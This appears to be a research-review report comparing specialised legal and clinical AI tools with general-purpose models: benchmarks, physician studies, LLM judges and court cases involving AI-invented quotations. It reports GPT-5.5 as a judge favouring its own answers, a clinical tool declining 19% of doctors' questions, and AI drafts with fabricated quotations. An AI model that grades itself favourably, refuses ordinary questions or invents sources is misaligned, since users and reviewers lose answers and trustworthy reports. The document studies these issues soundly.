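Chen and colleagues compared the models by running them all in the same harness, the software that takes a model through a task. A planning step divides the question into three to five topics. For each topic, a separate copy of the model searches Westlaw and the publisher's other collections, and another step condenses the documents it finds. A final step writes the report. Legal and tax experts wrote 53 legal and 48 tax questions, each with a list of points that a good answer needs. GPT-4.1 judged the reports.

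| | Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, legal: citation support | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Large model, legal: completeness | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Large model, tax: citation support | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Large model, tax: completeness | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Small model, legal: citation support | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Small model, legal: completeness | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
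| Small model, tax: citation support | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Small model, tax: completeness | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Citation support on legal questions fell 14 points from Qwen to Snowdon, then rose 12 points from Snowdon to Thomson. The technical report stresses the gain, but the later training only recovered most of the earlier loss. Connecting the original Qwen model to Westlaw would have produced citations that were at least as well supported.

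Completeness improved on Qwen, by 5 points on legal questions and 12 on tax. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two models on 53 questions has a standard error of about 0.03, or 3 points. The 2-point loss in legal citation support could easily be chance, and so could the 5-point gain in completeness. The 12-point gain in tax is much harder to attribute to chance.

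The small model improved on both measures, perhaps because it started lower. A note in the technical report seems to mean that only the small model kept receiving the citation-support reward while it practised complete research tasks, which would help explain why its citations ended up better supported than the large model's. But its answers also became less relevant, with its relevance score on legal questions falling from 0.99 to 0.86.

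Training had larger effects on other legal tasks. On Harvey's benchmark, Thomson scored 85.7 and Qwen scored 70.6. On a test of finding drafting errors in contracts, such as wrong cross-references, Thomson scored 56.3, up from 40.9. Its score on US bar examination questions rose from 86.8 to 90.8. On Stanford's LegalBench, a large collection of short legal reasoning tasks, its score rose from 78.8 to 82.3, but the legal training probably didn't cause that gain, because Snowdon had already reached 82.8 without any of the legal pre-training.

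The average over 24 groups of tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, but about half of that gain comes from two groups. The political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 97.3, and on long documents Qwen scored 53.0 and Thomson 75.3. The long-document gain looks suspicious, because the much smaller Qwen model scored 73.8 and Snowdon scored 74.6. A fault in the test of the large Qwen model seems more likely than a real weakness that value training fixed. Without these two groups, the average gain is a little under 3 points.

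### What the training made worse

Thomson scored lower than Qwen on five groups of tests:

| Group of tests | Qwen | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled cases and missing facts | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Factual recall and faithfulness to supplied text | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Resistance to unsafe or misleading requests | 95.9 | 93.4 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |

In their opening summary of the results, Chen and colleagues name only coding as an area of forgetting, but the first row matters far more to a lawyer. It combines two tests. One measures whether the model can detect that a question leaves out something essential, such as the jurisdiction, and Thomson's score on it rose from 52.7 to 57.9. In the other, a user asks the model to draft an argument that relies on an overruled case, and the model should refuse or explain that the case is no longer good law.

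The technical report does not give separate scores for the overruled cases. If the published figure is the plain average of the two tests, the large Qwen model handled about 81% of these cases correctly, Snowdon about 33%, Thomson about 63%, and Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.8 about 99%. The test has 1,616 items, so chance cannot explain gaps this large.

The drop at Snowdon suggests that the value training caused the loss and that the later stages recovered only part of it. But the small model's estimated score rose overall, from 42% to 53%, so the loss may depend on the model as well as the method. Testing this would require giving Qwen the legal training without first turning it into Snowdon.

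Much of the loss in the third row may well come from the abstention test, which checks whether the model answers "unknown" when the supplied text lacks the necessary detail. Scores hardly changed on two other parts of that group, recalling facts and noticing that two documents contradict each other.

### Could extra computing have done the same job?

One experiment in the technical report compares training directly with a system-level alternative. In this procedure, called fusion, the model writes three answers to the same question and then a final one that draws on all three. It needs no training, but it takes about four times as much computing for every question. These are average scores over four groups of tests:

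| | One answer | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| Thomson | 71.9 | 73.9 |

Training alone added 6.8 points, and fusion alone added 6.1. Together they added 8.8, not 12.9, because their effects overlap.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training is better value because the company pays for it once but pays for fusion on every question. They are probably right for a publisher that handles millions of questions, but a firm with a few thousand difficult questions a year could get about nine-tenths of the gain on these tests from an open model without this training and some extra computing. The comparison excludes the full research tasks, so it may not hold where search matters most.

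### What the legal databases contributed

In a blind study, 35 attorney editors wrote 3,035 tasks from their own work, 2,009 of them legal. For each task, they compared an answer from Thomson with one from a rival OpenAI or Anthropic system. Thomson had the publisher's legal tools and Reuters news, while the rivals had only web search.

The editors preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of the legal comparisons, depending on the rival, and preferred the rival in 26% to 33%. They also answered questions about each response, with "yes" scored as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as zero. The table shows these scores, with Thomson's first.

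| Rival | Is the answer legally sound? | Is it complete? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.0 to 88.4 | 88.8 to 80.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.0 to 86.4 | 89.6 to 80.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.4 to 88.6 | 89.3 to 82.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.2 to 89.8 | 91.5 to 83.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7 to 84.9 | 87.3 to 82.2 |

Each rival attempted about 400 legal tasks, so differences of a point or two in soundness could be chance. The editors preferred Thomson's answers mainly because they covered more, and rated them about as sound as answers from systems with no access to Westlaw. The specialised tools in the Vals AI study had likewise only matched ChatGPT on accuracy.

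Another part of the study removed Thomson's legal tools and left it with only Reuters news. On legal tasks, the editors preferred the full system 57% of the time and the reduced one 24%. On general tasks, they slightly preferred the reduced system, by 39% to 32%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of Thomson's lead came from its legal tools. The full system won about 2.4 times as often as it lost against the reduced one, and about 1.6 to 2.5 times as often against the rivals. If these ratios can be used to compare systems that weren't matched directly, as chess ratings are, Thomson without its legal tools would have been level with the weakest rival and behind the others. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, which would have had only a news archive while the rivals had the whole web. Still, it suggests that the legal databases account for much of the editors' preference.

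The study did not include the original Qwen model with the same legal tools. That comparison would have shown whether lawyers notice any difference from the training.

### Does training add what access cannot?

Thomson Reuters (2026) said in its launch announcement that proprietary training and human expertise produce "gains that content access alone does not", disputing the idea that a capable general-purpose model needs only the right content to perform at an expert level. One of the company's product pages describes the training material as content that "no general-purpose model can touch".

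An early comparison, which the company ran in July, could not test this claim because Thomson had access to Westlaw and Practical Law while its rivals searched the open web. Bob Ambrogi of LawNext called it "less a test of the models than of the retrieval sources" and asked what would happen if the rivals had Westlaw too. Hron replied that the company had also run that test. Across four models with access to the company's content, overall scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.91, and Thomson scored 0.89.

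The technical report, published later, gives a fuller list. These are overall scores for legal research, out of 100, with the same harness and the publisher's search tools:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 89.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.0 |
| Thomson | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 |
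| Snowdon | 78.4 |

Three models without the company's training scored at least as high as Thomson once they could search the company's content. Qwen came within 1.6 points. For legal research, these results support the assumption the company set out to challenge, that a strong general-purpose model with access to the right content can do as well as a specialist. The ranking among the top five means little because the test had only 53 questions.

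The evidence supports the claim better if it means that training can improve a particular model beyond what access gives it. Thomson's model wrote clearly more complete tax reports than Qwen did with the same tools, and its scores on Harvey's benchmark and on a test of contract errors rose by about 15 points each. But Opus 4.8 scored higher on both tests without such training. The company gained a model that performs close to the leading ones and that it can control and run cheaply. That may well be worth $40 million to a publisher with many customers, but it is a different benefit from fewer errors.

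The results also do not show that proprietary content caused the gains, because the training included general text, preference pairs from public data and long practice with search tools as well. To separate the effect of the content from that of the method, researchers would need a version trained in the same way on public case law alone. The company has used less than 10% of its content so far, so a larger effect remains possible.

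SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports another comparison from Andrew Bean, one of the company's researchers. Thomson was broadly competitive with leading models when all had only the web, and equal or slightly better when connected to the publisher's content. This could be because Thomson had learned to use those particular tools, or because only Thomson had the content.

### What outsiders have measured

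Thomson Reuters ran most of these tests itself, and the conditions have sometimes favoured its model. In its first benchmark results, on July 31, Thomson Reuters (2026) compared Thomson with three rivals. Ambrogi pointed out that Thomson used extra computing on some tasks, while GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning switched off. Hron answered that the extra computing had raised Thomson's overall average only from 0.787 to 0.789.

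The effect on a single test could be larger. On PRBench Legal Hard, a set of difficult open-ended legal questions, Thomson led in July with 0.352 to GPT-5.5's 0.333. In the technical report, Thomson scored 0.316 with a single answer, which would have put it behind GPT-5.5 even when GPT-5.5 ran without reasoning.

Vals AI has run some outside tests of Thomson. Its Legal Research Bench has a private test set of 208 questions, which models answer by searching public case law and the web rather than Westlaw. Thomson earned 73.4% of the available points with one answer and 78.6% with fusion. On tax questions, it scored 44.0% with one answer and 52.8% with fusion.

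Those legal scores give partial credit. The benchmark's main measure counts an answer as correct only if it includes every required point, and the average question has about nine. If a model had a 73% chance of including each point, independently of the others, only about 6% of its answers would include all nine. Real successes cluster on the easier questions, so the true share is probably much higher, though still likely far below 73%. Chen and colleagues report only the partial-credit figure. They also give no Vals AI score for Qwen, so this test does not isolate the effect of the training either.

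The launch announcement also quotes two law professors who had early access. Jonathan Choi of Washington University gave Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude questions from a corporate tax course. All three answered correctly, but he preferred Thomson's responses overall and especially liked the links to treatises. Samuel Dahan of Queen's University found Thomson's citations "generally competitive" with those of leading models on Canadian employment law. These are brief impressions that the company chose to publish. The treatise links also depend as much on what the system can search as on how the company trained the model.

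Outside researchers can now test the training, because Thomson Reuters has released the weights of a small version of its model for academic and non-commercial use. They could give it and Qwen3.6-35B the same public search tools and have lawyers grade the answers blind.

The company will first offer customers the large model in Tabular Analysis, a feature of CoCounsel Legal that extracts the same details from many documents at once. It continues to use other companies' models elsewhere in CoCounsel. Extraction is a different task from research, so the model's research scores are weak evidence of how well the feature works. To find out how well it reads contracts, a firm would have to test it on contracts whose contents the firm has already checked.

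## Do specialised clinical tools answer better than general-purpose models?

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are products that search medical literature to answer doctors' questions. OpenEvidence draws on journal articles and guidelines and is free to doctors because it carries advertising. UpToDate Expert AI is made by Wolters Kluwer, which owns the medical reference work UpToDate. In June 2026, two research groups published comparisons of such tools with leading general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions.

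### Physicians preferred OpenEvidence on its own users' questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that US doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. A language model lightly reworded the questions to remove identifying details. OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models that could search the web (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) then answered them.

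The graders were 149 practising physicians, who received questions from their own specialties. They saw two answers side by side without knowing which systems had written them. In 1,156 comparisons, they rated which answer was better on each of five qualities, using a scale from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better".

The main measure is the win difference:

Win difference = share of comparisons won − share of comparisons lost

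Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians rated OpenEvidence's answer more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, and called the rest equal. OpenEvidence's win difference against GPT-5.5 is therefore 30.3 points. A system's overall figure is the average of its win differences against the other three. These are the overall figures from the main analysis, in which physicians saw the answers without their citations:

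| | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | +3.5 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | +0.5 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 |

Each row adds up to about zero, because a win for one system is a loss for another. The figures rank the four systems but do not show how many answers were wrong. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 9.6 points when only "much better" counted as a win, so most of the lead came from answers that physicians rated somewhat better.

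The accuracy ratings probably reflect physicians' impressions more than careful checking. The median physician took 127 seconds to read two answers and rate all five qualities. OpenEvidence had its largest lead in source quality, but these physicians could judge the sources only from what the text mentioned. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers also did not agree closely. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.09 on verifiability and between 0.23 and 0.38 on the other four qualities.

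### General-purpose models came out ahead at NYU

Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, had published the opposite result in *Nature Medicine* on June 12. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Dennstädt's article *Medicine*, written for the technology site heise, they used three tests: 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 tasks from HealthBench, and 100 questions that NYU doctors had asked the hospital's own GPT service.

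Twelve physicians graded the answers to the doctors' questions from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Only this test included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
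| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The MedQA results are weak evidence against the clinical tools as a group, since OpenEvidence got only three fewer questions right than Claude. The gap on HealthBench is much larger. On the doctors' own questions, the general-purpose models scored about a third of a mark higher, but the difference in safety ratings was not statistically significant. However, the graders often noted incomplete content and safety-relevant omissions in OpenEvidence's answers.

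UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the doctors' questions, while the general-purpose models declined between 1% and 3%. The tool's average score therefore depends heavily on how the graders marked refusals. If each refusal got the lowest mark of 1, its other answers averaged about 3.7, slightly above Gemini's score. If each got a 2, its other answers averaged about 3.4, still below the general-purpose models.

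The same team released an earlier comparison in December 2025, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which used only MedQA and HealthBench. GPT-5 scored 96.2% on MedQA and 97.0% on HealthBench, where OpenEvidence scored 74.3% and UpToDate Expert AI 75.2%. The paper is an early version of the same research, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

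The clinical tools also have the same MedQA scores in both versions, 89.6% and 88.4%, although the general-purpose models are different. The researchers probably kept the tools' answers from autumn 2025 and replaced the general-purpose models with newer ones. If so, the published MedQA results compare 2026 models with 2025 versions of the clinical tools.

### Do the questions explain the conflict?

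Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may use OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for different purposes. Each study drew its real questions from one type of tool, and that type did better. Doctors who already trust OpenEvidence with certain questions may well be sending it the ones it answers best.

Eric Oermann, the senior author of the NYU study, told STAT News that NYU's doctors tended to ask short questions, while those in the OpenEvidence study were far longer (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). But length seems unlikely to be the main difference. Feng and colleagues published a random sample of 20 of their questions, and none is longer than one sentence. One example is "What happens to free T3 levels during pregnancy?"

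HealthBench provides a better test because both groups used its questions. The NYU researchers scored answers against HealthBench's rubrics, and OpenEvidence scored 14 to 25 points below the general-purpose models. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions directly, and OpenEvidence came first, with a win difference in accuracy of 14.1 points. The source of the questions therefore cannot fully explain the different results. It may explain part of the difference, since OpenEvidence's lead was smaller here than on its own users' questions, but the margin of error (3 to 25 points) is wide enough that the two leads could be equal.

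The HealthBench comparison is not perfectly matched because the second group tested newer versions of the products. But the grading method seems to matter at least as much as the choice of questions.

### Grading, length and search

A rubric can reward style as well as medical content. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* reports OpenEvidence's complaint that one of its answers scored 20% lower because it lacked a particular email header. In the December version of the NYU research, the clinical tools did significantly worse than the general-purpose models on HealthBench questions about emergency referrals and about adapting an explanation to the reader. The clinical tools are written for doctors, who have less need for plain language or advice to go to hospital, so some of these lost points may have little to do with how useful the tools are to them.

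Comparing two answers directly avoids a fixed list of points, but it lets length influence the result. These are the win differences for accuracy when a system's answer was the longer or the shorter of the two:

| System | Its answer was longer | Its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 |

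Every system did better when its answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which is much of the reason it came last. On these figures, its average would have been about −11 instead of about −19 if it had written the longer answer half the time. When Claude and Gemini wrote the shorter answer, they did about as badly as GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence still led when its answer was shorter, so length does not explain why it came first.

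Graders' familiarity with OpenEvidence may have slightly increased its lead. About half had an account with the company, and they gave it an accuracy lead of 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 among the others. Both groups preferred it, so familiarity explains only part of the result. Who took part is a larger uncertainty, because OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians and only 1.2% completed the evaluation.

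Feng and colleagues had turned on web search for the general-purpose models, so the lack of a search tool doesn't explain why they lost. Search may even have made them perform worse, as ordinary retrieval did for GPT-5.4 in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. In the NYU results, Google's AI Overview, which builds its answers from search results, scored about as low as the clinical tools and well below Gemini. This is only a hint that search lowers performance, because AI Overview also differs from Gemini in other ways.

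Instructions could also matter. OpenEvidence's product is designed to answer doctors, but Feng and colleagues gave the general-purpose models little guidance on how to do so. They acknowledge that prompts written for each model might have improved the results.

### Who ran and paid for the studies

OpenEvidence had a large role in the study in which it performed best. Palmer reports that the company approached the researchers three days after the NYU paper appeared. It then supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, emailed the surveys from June 16 and paid the physicians who responded.

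None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance, and the statistician did not know which system was which. They have published the questions, answers and ratings. These precautions protect the analysis well but cannot correct for a set of questions that suits OpenEvidence.

The December version of the NYU research discloses no funding from a company whose product it tested. It does disclose that Oermann consults for Google and holds shares in three other companies. Google's Gemini later came first on two of the three published tests.

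OpenEvidence alleges a further, undisclosed conflict of interest. It claims that the NYU researchers asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). The company asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper. Oermann replied that his team stands by the study and disclosed its interests as the hospital and journal require. The team first submitted the paper on December 1, 2025, more than six months before publication.

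The company's other main objection was that general-purpose models may have been trained on the public test questions and their answers. The journal's reviewers had also criticised the two benchmarks, and the NYU team added the doctors' questions in response. Those questions were not public, so prior exposure probably does not explain the general-purpose models' lead on them. But outsiders cannot check whether the questions were a fair selection, because the team released only samples.

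OpenEvidence also uses such benchmarks in its own publicity. In 2025 it announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, whereas the NYU team measured 89.6% on questions of the same style. In September 2026 it announced that its new Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA, as Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. If exposure to MedQA's questions makes a rival's 97% unreliable, OpenEvidence's 100% calls for the same caution.

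### Counting severe errors instead

A third study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated July 2026), measured the harm that following an answer could do. It used 100 cases based on written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford, plus ten variants of each case with changes that should not affect the advice. For every case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An answer contained a severe error if it recommended an action that all three considered severely harmful, or left out one whose omission they all considered severely harmful.

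OpenEvidence and three other clinical tools, from Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. Doing nothing would have counted as a severe error in 37% of cases. The differences among the four clinical tools were small enough that they could be due to chance, although Doximity advertised that it had outranked OpenEvidence.

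Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. The grading software often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it, which favours systems that spell everything out. When the researchers instructed the systems to give complete advice, the general-purpose models improved and the clinical tools got worse, probably because the clinical tools already had suitable instructions. This narrowed the gap, but the clinical tools remained ahead as a group.

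The study's listed funders include no company whose product was tested. Three of the authors have consulted for Google, but this is unlikely to have produced the result, because Google's general-purpose models did worse than the clinical tools.

The study also suggests that the clinical tools may have done badly at NYU because the team there had to enter its questions by hand, whereas Feng and colleagues used direct software access. The NOHARM researchers typed the 100 original cases into several products by hand before they obtained direct access, and every tool tested both ways scored lower with manual entry. The manual tests took place some weeks before the automatic ones, so product updates may explain part of the difference.

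Another problem was that manual testing had given the companies the 100 original cases through their products before the automatic test, and the researchers had shared each company's results with it. Lazarus (2026) reports a related objection to Doximity's score in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, argued that a rigorous method would not let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for a second test.

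To check for memorised answers, the researchers trained one model on the 30% of cases they had published. It did almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. No real product showed this pattern, which is good evidence that none had learned only the published cases. The check could miss a company that had trained its product on all 100 cases, but there is no evidence that any did.

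### LLM judges agreed on the winner but not on the rest

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the physicians' comparisons. Like the physicians, the models generally chose OpenEvidence as the best system, but they ranked the other three differently, and their judgments showed larger gaps between systems.

The researchers measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. Four systems form six pairs, and each pair is either in the same order in both rankings or in the opposite order:

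Tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

A judge that ranks the right system first has three of the six pairs in the right order, so its tau cannot be below zero. If it then ordered the other three systems at random, its tau would average 0.5. Across the five qualities, the average tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude, −0.200 for GPT-5.5 and −0.067 for a jury that combined all three.

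So none of the judges did better than picking the correct winner and ranking the rest at random would have done. GPT-5.5 and the jury must also each have ranked a system other than the winner first on at least one quality. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, although the physicians ranked it last on both. Some other disagreements matter less. For example, the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate, so reversing their order was not a clear mistake.

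This is a reason to be cautious about the HealthBench half of the dispute. GPT-4.1 graded the December comparison, in which another OpenAI model came first, and a panel of three AI models graded the published one. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, told STAT News that such graders "tend to reward family resemblance". Such a bias could have changed the ranking of the general-purpose models. It is a less convincing explanation for the clinical tools' low scores, because judges from the same model families generally preferred OpenEvidence when they had no rubric.

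A judge is more reliable when it has something specific to check. The NOHARM researchers used Gemini models to match each answer to a list of actions that physicians had rated. The models agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (scores of 0.80 and 0.78 out of 1). The judges in the OpenEvidence study had only the question and two answers, which left much more room for their own preferences.

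The same distinction applies to other results that rest on LLM judges. A large gap on a detailed checklist is fairly good evidence that one system is better, but small gaps are not good evidence of how closely matched systems rank. For example, an LLM also judged Thomson Reuters' legal research test, and the top scores are too close to rank those systems with confidence.

### Why the results do not separate training from retrieval

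The makers of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI do not publish their systems' designs, base models or training methods, the NYU researchers note in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Comparing the finished products therefore measures the combined effect of retrieval, instructions and any medical training.

Both groups nevertheless offered explanations for their results. The experiments don't directly support any of them, because nobody removed or replaced a part of either tool. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's success to "substantial engineering and customization", which could mean training, retrieval or both. The NYU researchers suspect that general-purpose models benefit from more training data and faster development, and Vishwanath and colleagues add that poor retrieval may have worsened the clinical tools' results.

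The NOHARM results slightly narrow the possible explanations. Four clinical tools from different companies all made fewer severe errors than the general-purpose models, and all four use retrieval. But all four are also designed to give doctors clinical advice, and the effect of the added instructions shows that such design choices matter.

The advantage of retrieval was clearer in 2024. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenEvidence, three general-purpose models without search, and ChatRWD, a tool that runs new analyses of patient records, on 50 questions. Nine physicians, who could tell which system had written each answer, judged 24% of OpenEvidence's answers relevant and based on evidence, compared with 2% to 10% for the general-purpose models. ChatRWD scored highest, at 58%, but its maker, Atropos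 Health, ran the study.

Much of the general-purpose models' failure came from invented references. The researchers could not find about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations or more than 40% of Claude's and Gemini's, while OpenEvidence invented none. OpenEvidence still seems to avoid inventing references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 of its citations and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not test whether the sources supported its claims. General-purpose models can now search too, so the 2024 gap is a poor guide to how the products compare today.

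## Does review by a lawyer or doctor catch what the tool gets wrong?

The lawyer or doctor who reads an answer is the last check, after the search, the model and any automatic verifier. A reviewer can catch wrong answers but can also overrule right ones. Court records contain many errors that lawyers missed, but they don't show how often lawyers miss them. Medical trials come closer to measuring that rate, because researchers can plant errors and see how doctors respond.

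### Invented citations in court

In 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a database of court decisions about material that AI had made up. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, usually a fake citation. He leaves out fake citations that no court discussed and mere allegations of hallucination, but includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was the source.

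*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Of 50 decisions in the database from November 4 to 17, 2025, 29 involved such people, 19 involved lawyers, one involved an expert and one a judge. In 11 of the 50, the faults were false quotations, misdescribed sources or repealed law rather than invented sources. A citation lookup would miss most of these faults.

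New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. AI use was probably still growing. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates had used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Part of the fall may be temporary, because Charlotin seems to find many decisions late. Subtracting the 2026 cases, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, from his current total leaves 944 for earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of only 712 at the end of December 2025, which suggests that he added about 230 of the earlier cases after that.

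The database cannot measure how well lawyers review AI drafts, because it leaves out errors they caught before filing and errors no judge noticed. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, either.

### A brief with real cases and false quotations

Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a 40-year career, worked for six hours on a draft from a specialist legal tool and still filed its errors. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the case in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026). Howe's client was appealing a sentence that the trial judge had increased because of the client's leading role in drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded the trial documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which wrote a first draft of the brief. Howe then added to it in the same file.

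| Claim in the brief | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| The sentencing guidelines' commentary states that "mere presence or knowledge" does not make someone a participant | The quotation does not exist |
| In *Washington*, the court reversed a similar increase | The court upheld the increase, and the brief's quotation does not exist |
| In *Anthony*, the court struck out an increase because the defendant had directed nobody | The court did so over a counting question, the defendant had conceded the role, and the quotation does not exist |

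All three sources are real, so a citation lookup would have found nothing wrong. Searching each source for the quoted words would have exposed all three false quotations, probably within minutes. The judges first became suspicious because of the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Howe admitted that the AI had produced the errors and that he had not properly verified the draft. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It also criticised him for leaving staff, rather than a lawyer, to supervise the AI's work. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

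The judges cited the 2024 test by Magesh and colleagues as a warning about tools from trusted providers. That test covered products older than CoCounsel, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out. The opinion also does not establish whether CoCounsel's search or its language model caused the errors.

A firm's own safeguards can fail in much the same way. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had rules for using AI and had trained over 200 of its staff. When the lawyer learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate accounts of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

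UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that the authorities exist would not have stopped either lawyer, because the cases were real.

### When the model reviews the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician decides first and a tool called AI Consult then looks for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool over nearly 40,000 patient visits. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, with instructions that included a summary of relevant guidelines.

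The software called the model whenever a clinician finished typing in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moved on. The model returned a colour:

- Green: no concerns.
- Yellow: moderate concerns, which the clinician could open or ignore.
- Red: a safety-critical problem, which the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

An earlier version of Penda's tool ran only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda also considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

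Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used it. The error rates below are approximate and are calculated from the published reductions in errors for the main study period.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
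| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

About half of the visits still had a treatment error when clinicians used the tool. The reviewing physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error (their agreement scored 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the difference between the groups is more reliable than either group's error rate. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better to someone reading only the record. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the reviewing physicians and took part in the analysis.

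At first, many clinicians did not act on the alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for a comparison group, for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds. Colleagues coached the clinicians, and managers told each one how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts then fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

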